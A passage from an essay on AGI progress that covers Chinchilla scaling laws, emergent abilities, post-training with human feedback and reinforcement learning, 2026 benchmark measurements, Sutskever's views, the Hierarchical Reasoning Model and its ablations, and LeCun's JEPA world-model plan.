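Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its additional training data lowers the loss by more. The formula also shows how to find the best split of compute between parameters and data. A 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss in proportion to α times the parameter term, and a 1% increase in data lowers it in proportion to β times the data term. At the best split these two products are equal, because otherwise shifting compute between parameters and data could lower the loss further. For Gopher the products are 0.018 and 0.048, so a 1% increase in data would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as a 1%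 increase in parameters. For Chinchilla both are 0.028.

The original constants give 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, which implies that DeepMind should have made the model smaller still and trained it on about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The correction removes this contradiction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were also ambiguous, by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed at about 20 with every count.

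This ratio replaced the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended that anyone with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the Chinchilla law was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times for one the size of Google's PaLM. So the 2020 recipe worked, but one of its quantities was badly off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the new ratio of 20 to 1 is best only for minimising the training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model with far more training, since it costs less to run.

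The law predicts steady progress, but only with large increases in compute. Ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, which would take 100 times the compute, would lower the predicted loss from 1.974 to 1.886. Forecasts that far out are less certain than the smooth curves suggest. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those found by the standard method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of that spread came from poor fitting, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

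### From loss to abilities

A loss of 1.9996 means that Gopher gives the actual next token a probability of 13.5% on (geometric) average, and 1.9739 means that Chinchilla gives it 13.9%. The difference is small for one token, but it makes Chinchilla's probability for a whole passage of 100 tokens 13 times as high. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the same change in training raised the score from 60.0% to 67.6%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. The formula predicts neither the exam score nor the fact that Chinchilla would improve in 51 of the subjects and get worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

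Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four or five digits. Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring. If an answer has five tokens and gets credit only when all are right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per token it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a jump in the score. Wei and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation, but point out that jumps also occur on tasks where the model only picks a category.

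*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Suppose more training raises the probability of the right option from 20% to 30%, and that of the most tempting wrong option from 15% to 35%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than before.

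The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss with a curve fitted to smaller models, and predicted its pass rate on a subset of a programming test with another. The report also says that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". For example, larger models had been doing worse on one task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, moved in the wrong direction, jumped or showed no trend. The result sometimes depended on the details of the experiment. Scores on one common-sense test improved smoothly in one group's setup but rose and fell in another's. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may reduce this unpredictability.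 *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the more encouraging result that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as their training data are the same. Even then, it is hard to know in advance which abilities those will be.

Scaling laws can forecast a model's error on text fairly well within the range already observed, but somebody then has to guess what a system with that error can do. This is their main weakness for predicting when AGI will arrive.

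### Three strong claims

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the most general case for scale in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3. His essay *Scaling Hypothesis* treats "the blessings of scale as the secret of AGI", meaning that networks kept getting better at generalising as they grew and trained on more varied data. On this theory, intelligence is what simple neural units and learning algorithms produce given enough diverse experience. In a later note, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he complained that people had come to find such progress boringly obvious, and observed that "the curves have not bent".

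The second claim followed the release of Gato, DeepMind's attempt to extend the approach beyond text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters on text, images, video games and robot control, turning words, button presses and joint movements into tokens. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* reports that Gato reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 simulated tasks, matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games, and stacked blocks with a robot arm in about 50% of trials, against 49% for a specialised system.

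Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, answered a sceptical article with a post that The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reproduces: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He also listed what remained to be done, including smarter memory, more modalities and "INNOVATIVE DATA", although the slogan, read literally, means that only size was missing. Better memory is a research problem that more chips alone won't solve. Gato gave the slogan weak support. It learned mostly from recordings of specialist programs that had already mastered each task, so it showed that one network can hold many skills but gave much less evidence about whether such a network can learn new ones.

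Gary Marcus replied within days. The Decoder's *Deepmind is Gato a precursor for general artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying if his children routinely made such errors, he would take them to a neurologist. He called the approach "Alt Intelligence", in which huge amounts of data about human behaviour substitute for intelligence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the third claim in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, where he wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is a demanding standard even though it leaves out jobs of little economic value. Altman did not describe the method or say how much of it already worked, so compared with the earlier recipes this was hardly a recipe. When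 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, he told reporters that the model still lacked something important, because it did not keep learning from what it encountered in use. OpenAI could have known how to build AGI before building it, but if the missing part was continual learning and the company had no working method for that in January, Altman knew less than he claimed.

His colleague Greg Brockman was more guarded in 2026. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, quotes him as saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there", and that the technology was superhuman at many tasks but failed at some very basic ones. Brockman did not specify what he was counting, whereas Goertzel had counted parts when he called CogPrime 40% complete.

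### What developers added after pretraining

A pretrained network continues text, so if a user types a question, it may well add more questions, as in an exam paper. *Instruction tuning* trains the network further on examples of instructions with good responses. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which instruction tuning harmed models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, though other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models.

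*Human feedback* goes further. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to give each response a score *r*, so that the chance of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A lead of two points corresponds to an 88% preference. The developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2022, people preferred the responses of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

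The score only measures what people like, and people can like a wrong answer. Mathematics and programming allow a better reward, because a computer can check the final number or run the code. In *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, the model attempts each problem several times. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, training makes the token choices in those four more likely and the choices in the other twelve less likely. The cleanest published test is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek applied only this kind of training to a pretrained model, with no human-written examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on a single attempt at a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

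During this training R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions and to go back over its own steps. This is *reasoning at run time*, which OpenAI had introduced commercially in September 2024 with its o1 models. It helps because a network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion for a network of Chinchilla's size. A network that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers does 10,000 times as much calculation as one that answers in a single token, and it can store intermediate results in the text. The idea began as a way of phrasing requests, which Wei and colleagues report was useful only for models above about 100 billion parameters.

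Finally, developers gave the models tools. The model writes a command, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back into the text. A model that is unreliable at multiplying long numbers can write a line of code to do it. A language model becomes an agent when it repeats this cycle for hours, editing files and running tests.

### Details or missing ingredients

One way to judge each addition is to ask whether more pretraining would have given the same result at an affordable price. In at least one case, a larger model did not need the supposedly missing ingredient. GPT-3, when given a single example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture was at fault and suggested a network that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic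 type of architecture as GPT-3 and about three times the parameters.

Instruction tuning and human feedback seem closer to details of the recipe, at least for ability. Ouyang and colleagues tuned their largest model with less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. So little training can't have given the network most of its knowledge. It made the network apply that knowledge to users' requests, which mattered a great deal for sales.

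Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is harder to dismiss in this way. Text on the internet usually shows the finished proof without the failed attempts, so pretraining teaches little about recovering from mistakes. A checker supplies information that the text lacks, and the Chinchilla formula has no term for it. The best counter-evidence is a 2025 study in which Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem. The pretrained models solved as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning, or more. This suggests that the training mostly makes rare successes common. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 independent attempts. But a system that is right 2% of the time and can't identify its correct answers is useless for most purposes. The models in the study had also received little reinforcement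 learning compared with those of 2026.

So the 2020 recipe, next-word prediction at ever larger scale, was probably missing at least one real ingredient, which means that of the five conditions, it probably failed the one requiring a complete list of parts. Branwen's broader version is more complete, since "diverse experience" can include practice with rewards. The later additions still depended on the recipe, as the early failures with small models show. They were also fairly easy to find. Reinforcement learning was already decades old, and o1 came about four years after GPT-3, whereas backpropagation became widely known only 28 years after the first perceptron.

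Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that all of this gives the machine too much credit. He lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, from the training data and the number of layers to the prompt, and one that the machine contributes, adjusting the parameters. One of his examples is a study that credited a language model with outperforming doctors at medical diagnosis. The researchers had spent a lot of time refining the model's prompt, whereas the doctors who used the same model wrote theirs in a few minutes. This is a fair warning about individual results, but the list is a misleading measure of how much people and the machine each contribute, because its items differ so much in size. The number of layers is a single number, while the machine may adjust hundreds of billions of parameters. People also choose most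 of the items on Roitblat's list once and use them for every task, whereas Ernst and Newell had to write a new description for every puzzle they gave to GPS.

### Measurements in 2026

To measure AI ability, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond that.

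The measure has limits even below 16 hours. It covers tasks with clear instructions and results that can be scored, and real work often has neither. Success half the time is also a low standard. A project made up of five stretches of this length, each with an independent 50% chance of success, would succeed about 3% of the time if nobody corrected errors in between.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1 at 142.3. GPT-5 later scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the model. The best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models arrived that year, which fits the view that they supplied a missing ingredient, but spending on compute was also rising. The index has no natural unit, so the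 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra doesn't show what share of the way to AGI it covers.

The most striking change is on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of original, unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The two figures come from slightly different sets because Epoch had since cut the tier from 50 problems to 43 while correcting errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath as a whole.

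Agents do much worse where nobody can check the answer automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with another company's model had much the same outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, these results would be expected if reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on tasks a computer can check, since no program can decide whether a research result is worth publishing.

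These results have made some sceptical claims out of date. Roitblat wrote in 2025 that models could report published solutions but could not solve problems that need a new insight. Unpublished research-level mathematics was a reasonable test of that, and the models passed it. Marcus argued in an October 2025 lecture, which Buntz quotes, that scaling had begun to fade, citing as evidence that GPT-5 was "just okay". But Epoch's index rose about as fast over the following year as before. Marcus also made a narrower point, that scaling laws are observations and not laws of nature, and that scale alone would not solve the core problems. Developers' success doesn't refute this, because they have relied on more than scale.

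Marcus has also gained support from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Many advocates of scale used the essay to justify their approach. Sutton has since praised Marcus for arguing "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs" (large language models).

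### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and was one of the strongest believers in scale. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thought research was now returning, "just with big computers". Scaling had attracted companies, he said, because they knew that more data and compute would give a better model, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what the models can do.

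Sutskever's main evidence was the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. A model could do brilliantly on hard programming tests, but when a user asked it to fix a bug, it might introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, because companies design the practice tasks for reinforcement learning with the tests in mind. Another student, who practises for 100 hours and does well, has the better career. Sutskever thought the underlying problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, and thought it needed ideas nobody had yet published.

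Scaling advocates answer that people have announced the end of progress many times. A week before the interview, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, who had worked on both Chinchilla and Gato, wrote that the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any the company had seen, with "no walls in sight". He credited better pretraining and better training afterwards. In Buntz's article, Brockman similarly argues that a better pretrained model makes fewer mistakes when it practises, so reinforcement learning goes faster, and that each early improvement helps at every later stage.

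The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Brockman also described OpenAI's newest pretraining run as the result of about two years of research, and Sutskever never proposed doing without large computers. They disagree about whether the missing ideas are improvements to the present method or a new way of learning. Both have an interest in the answer, because OpenAI and Google have far more compute than Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which has to compete on ideas.

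Results in the year after the interview favoured the advocates. Models built with the same broad method, but with more compute and many improvements, went from failing on most of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving them. Sutskever's claim, however, was about how well models generalise beyond their practice tasks, not that progress would plateau. Mathematics with checkable answers is very close to those tasks, so success there is weak evidence against him. Open-ended research is much further from them, and the two rejected results are what he would have expected.

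## Two recent alternatives: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and JEPA

Sutskever thought that AI needed a better way of learning, but he did not publish one. Other researchers have published designs. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore research company, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a very small network loosely modelled on the brain. It beat some large language models on a puzzle benchmark, and within about ten weeks outsiders had worked out why. Yann LeCun, who built the digit reader of 1989, has a much larger plan. He wants to replace language models with a system that learns how the world behaves, largely by watching video. Researchers have built and tested the core of this system, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), but other parts of the plan have not been built.

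### Two modules at two speeds

Some problems need more steps in sequence than a transformer has layers. Language models get around this by writing out intermediate steps, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, call "a crutch". Their network instead repeats its calculation internally.

HRM has two modules, each a small transformer with four layers. The fast module has a state *z*_L and the slow module a state *z*_H, both of which are lists of numbers. If *x* is the puzzle, the updates are

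$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \quad \text{at every step}$$

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \quad \text{after every second step}$$

The slow module is supposed to hold a plan while the fast one works out the details. Each pass consists of four fast updates and two slow ones, after which the network reads an answer from the slow state. It can run up to 16 passes, each starting where the last one ended, and a separate output learns when to stop. Over 16 passes, with six updates per pass and four layers per update, the puzzle goes through the equivalent of 384 layers. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the parameters.

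Wang and colleagues justified the two speeds with evidence from neuroscience, where higher brain areas tend to work on longer timescales. They also found that, after training, the slow module's activity used about three times as many independent dimensions as the fast module's, close to the ratio of 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. They acknowledged that this was only a correlation.

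Their main test was ARC-AGI-1, the first in a series of benchmarks meant to measure how well a system learns new tasks from a few examples. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The system has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. HRM, which has 27 million parameters, scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Wang and colleagues saw HRM as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation", but they also wrote that ARC-AGI's main purpose is to expose obstacles to AGI, not to certify that a system has reached it.

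The paper said that HRM needed only about 1,000 training examples. For ARC-AGI this meant 960 tasks, but the program created up to 1,000 versions of each by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids, so the network trained on nearly a million versions. The paper's summary also mentions "nearly perfect" results on hard Sudoku puzzles, which HRM achieved after training on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 it solved 55%, which is still impressive, since an ordinary transformer of the same size solved none.

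### What ARC Prize found by removing parts

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, first checked the score on 100 tasks it keeps off the internet. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, at a cost of $148.50. A network that had merely overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less. The drop from about 40% may be partly chance, because the standard error with 100 tasks is nearly five points. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

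ARC Prize then ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Wang and colleagues had not published a table of ablations, but they had released their code. The exact figures in the first two rows come from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which cites the ARC Prize analysis.

| Part of the system | Score without it | Score with it |
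|---|---|---|
| Two modules at different speeds, instead of a plain transformer of the same size | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| Repeated refinement of the answer | 19% | 39% |
| Training on 560 tasks besides the 400 in the test | 31% | 41% |

The hierarchy, which gave the model its name, added 3.3 points. Even that gain may overstate its value, because HRM used more compute than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. Using more or fewer fast and slow steps made the results worse.

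Refinement mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one in the test scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with a single pass.

The last row concerns what HRM had learned. Its training data included the example pairs from the 400 test tasks, but not the answers it would have to give. This is legitimate, since a person also studies the examples before answering. But HRM receives each new grid with the puzzle's identification number instead of the examples, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which number. Removing all the other tasks from training lowered the score by only ten points, so most of the score came from learning the rules of the test puzzles one by one. ARC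 Prize guessed that training a separate network for each puzzle would still give about 21%.

HRM therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until somebody trains it on that puzzle's examples, whereas a language model can read the examples in its prompt and answer straight away. *How to Train Your HRM* keeps the training requirement but explores ways to do most of the training before the test.

### A smaller network without the hierarchy

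Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, rebuilt HRM based on a simpler explanation of what it does. She argued that the slow state is just the current answer and the fast state is a set of working notes. A single network can update both. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) revises its notes six times using the puzzle and the current answer, then revises the answer using the notes, and repeats the process. It has two layers and about 7 million parameters, and it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where HRM had scored 40.3% and 5.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the 2025 competition, lists TRM as the first-prize winner for papers.

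Jolicoeur-Martineau also published the ablations that the HRM paper lacked. These are for hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 training examples:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| With two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| With four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| With the notes split into several levels | 77.6% |
| With the answer and notes in one state | 71.9% |
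| With HRM's shortcut in training | 56.5% |
| HRM itself | 55.0% |

The shortcut in the second-last row applies backpropagation only to the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues chose it because it saves memory and because the brain probably can't replay a long series of past states. They supported it with a theorem that holds once the states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM applied it while its states were still changing. When she ran backpropagation through a whole cycle of updates instead, TRM's score rose by 31 points. So repeated updates within a pass can matter a great deal, although they had seemed unimportant in HRM.

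She suspected that repeating a tiny network works better than using a larger one because a larger network memorises the few examples it has, but she said she had no theory to support this. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), which presents another network of this kind, similarly notes that HRM's gains may come largely from repetition rather than hierarchy. Many variants followed, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about ten.

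These networks have few parameters but use a lot of computation. TRM passes a puzzle through its two layers 21 times in each of 16 rounds, or 672 layer passes for one answer. On ARC-AGI it does this for about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and picks the most common answer, so one puzzle requires about 672,000 layer passes. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that, in general, reusing parameters saves storage but not sequential computation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that picking the most common answer added nearly 11 points, and that accuracy fell to zero when TRM received a blank or wrong identification number.

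HRM and TRM showed that a very small network can learn to solve hard puzzles from a small number of original examples, which few people expected. They are still far from general, because each benchmark needs its own trained network. The version of TRM that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes. Large language models have also overtaken them on ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

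### LeCun's plan and his case against language models

LeCun set out his plan in June 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could reason and plan. His answer has six modules. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. In LeCun's design:

- *perception* estimates the present state of the kitchen from the camera image;
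- the *world model*, a learned model of what happens next, predicts the results of possible movements;
- the *cost* module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is;
- the *actor* looks for the series of movements with the lowest cost;
- *short-term memory* stores states and their costs;
- the *configurator* sets up the other five for the task.

LeCun wanted the world model to learn mainly by prediction, because prediction provides more information than rewards or human labels. In slides from April 2022, he estimated that a reward gives a learner a few bits for some examples, a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the next frames of a video gives millions (LeCun, 2022). Turing had wanted to teach his child machine through language for the same reason, but LeCun thinks language isn't enough either.

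He has two main objections to language models. The first is that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, so he likes to say that AI systems lack the common sense of a cat. The second is that a model that writes one token at a time accumulates errors exponentially, according to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer would come out right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

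The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions no longer fit reasoning models, which can correct their own mistakes, so a wrong token need not ruin the answer. The objection about physical knowledge holds up better, because these models' success in mathematics is little evidence that they could run a kitchen. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026.

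### Predicting a representation

JEPA learns from video without predicting every pixel, because most of the pixels in a frame don't matter for planning. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers called a *representation*. A second network, the predictor, predicts the representation of the next frame or of a hidden part of the video. The two networks train together, so the encoder can learn to leave out details the predictor can't predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, which a robot seldom needs to know.

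This creates a problem called *collapse*. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling at a steady speed and a leaf that jumps at random between positions −1 and +1. The table gives the lowest average squared error the predictor can reach with each of three encoders.

| What the encoder keeps | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ball and leaf | 1 |
| Ball only | 0 |
| Nothing (the number 7 for every frame) | 0 |

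The second encoder is the useful one, but training that only reduces the prediction error does not favor it over the third, so designers have to rule out the third in some other way. One method takes the target from a copy of the encoder, whose parameters slowly follow those of the original, and never adjusts the target to fit the prediction. Another adds a penalty to the error when the representations of different frames are too alike, which gives the constant encoder the worst score.

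Once it has a predictor that takes actions into account, the system can plan. A person supplies an image of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a representation *z*_goal. Write *z* for the representation of the present scene and *P* for the predictor. The planner looks for the actions

$$a_1, \ldots, a_T \quad \text{that minimise} \quad \lVert P(z, a_1, \ldots, a_T) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

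The double bars stand for the distance between two representations. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

### V-JEPA 2 and a robot arm

The largest test of this idea so far came from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. This video had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data and compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements.

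| Task (average of two laboratories) | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for an arm in a new room with so little robot data, but they rest on only ten trials per task in each laboratory. Picking up and placing a box can hardly be easier than grasping one, so the higher success rate for picking and placing may come from chance or from the goal images.

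Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action, while Cosmos took four minutes and never managed to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's argument against predicting pixels, but it is weaker evidence than an ablation would be, because the two models differed in size, training data and much else. This was also apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

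To get the robot to pick up an object and place it, people gave it three images in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot worked towards the first image for four actions, the second for ten and the third for four. So people had already divided the task into steps, just as Ernst and Newell had to describe each puzzle for GPS. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well.

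V-JEPA 2 needed these intermediate images because its predictions get less accurate the further ahead it plans, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The loss of accuracy is very close to LeCun's own objection to language models. JEPA can limit this error by taking a new picture after each action, much as a language model can check its working. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes earlier results of planning with such models as "promising yet still limited".

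### Several levels of prediction

LeCun's 2022 plan proposed handling long tasks with a stack of JEPAs that would predict at several timescales, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. He did not explain how to build the stack. *VJEPA* (2026) calls the idea a blueprint that lacks a concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

More than four years later, Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, supplied both in *H-JEPA* (2026). They trained up to four stacked levels together. Each level has its own representation, and each of its steps covers twice as much time as a step on the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first state on this route becomes the goal for the next level down, and so on until the lowest level produces movements.

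The most successful test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot reached the goal in 18% of trials with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three. The added levels also reduced the computation needed for planning. A fourth level did not help. The higher levels kept the robot's place in the maze but dropped the position of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. This also made distances more useful for planning. On the lowest level, nearly every place looked equally far from the goal unless it was very close, so the planner could not use distance to measure progress.

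Zhang and colleagues tested whether the levels needed separate representations by comparing H-JEPA with a version that had the same levels, data and settings but used one representation throughout. In the maze, the three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often. In two of the other three simulated environments, the versions did about equally well. H-JEPA's hierarchy therefore passed the kind of test that HRM's had failed, though its separate representations clearly helped only in some tasks. They seem to help most when some things in the scene change much faster than others, which was not the case when the robot had to manipulate objects. The three-level model did badly in a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

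Real video caused another kind of collapse. In recordings of robot arms from many different rooms, the background never changes within a clip, so it is easy to predict. It differs between clips, so representing it also avoids the penalty for similar representations. The encoder therefore represented the room but not the arm, and planning performance fell to zero. The researchers fixed this by also requiring the system to infer the action taken between two successive representations, which it can't do without representing the arm. With this addition, a second level improved the plans, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers measured how closely planned paths matched those a human operator had taken, and they have not yet tested H-JEPA on a physical robot that responds to what it sees.

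*WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up, identifies two remaining weaknesses. Planning takes a lot of computation, and a bad goal set at a high level causes errors at every level below it. It addresses these by training another network to propose plans, so that the system doesn't have to search from scratch each time.

### A billion dollars and at least a decade

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) to pursue the plan. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, about 41 times what Goertzel had asked for in 2010, and had not released any commercial software. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the project "starts with fundamental research" and is not the kind of start-up that can release a product in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). It has an early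 partnership with Nabla, a French digital health firm. Its main visible output so far is research, including H-JEPA, several of whose authors work there.

LeBrun also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. McDermott complained about a similar use of flattering names in 1976.

LeCun has been much more careful about dates than Simon or Goertzel. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that getting such systems to work would take at least a decade and probably much more, because researchers had not yet met many of the problems. By that estimate, human-level AI would not arrive before 2034, so its absence in 2026 is not evidence against his plan. He is confident about the direction of research, and especially that language models will not lead to human-level AI. That claim is easier to test early, and the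 progress of language models since 2022 is more evidence against it than for it. A system may also combine the two approaches. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos very well for its size.

### Which modules exist

| Module in the 2022 plan | What V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA have |
|---|---|
| Perception | A working encoder, trained on a very large amount of video |
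| World model | Predictions a few seconds ahead for a real arm; several timescales, mostly in simulation |
| Actor | A search through possible actions, which works but is slow |
| Cost | The distance to a goal image that a person supplies |
| Short-term memory | A few recent frames |
| Configurator | None |

Perception and the world model have been built, and H-JEPA has turned one of the vaguest parts of the sketch into a program that others can test. Even the world model is incomplete, because the predictor in these systems gives a single future when several may be possible. A glass near the edge of a table, for example, may fall or stay. *VJEPA* predicts a range of futures instead, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes that approach as tested only in theory and in toy experiments.

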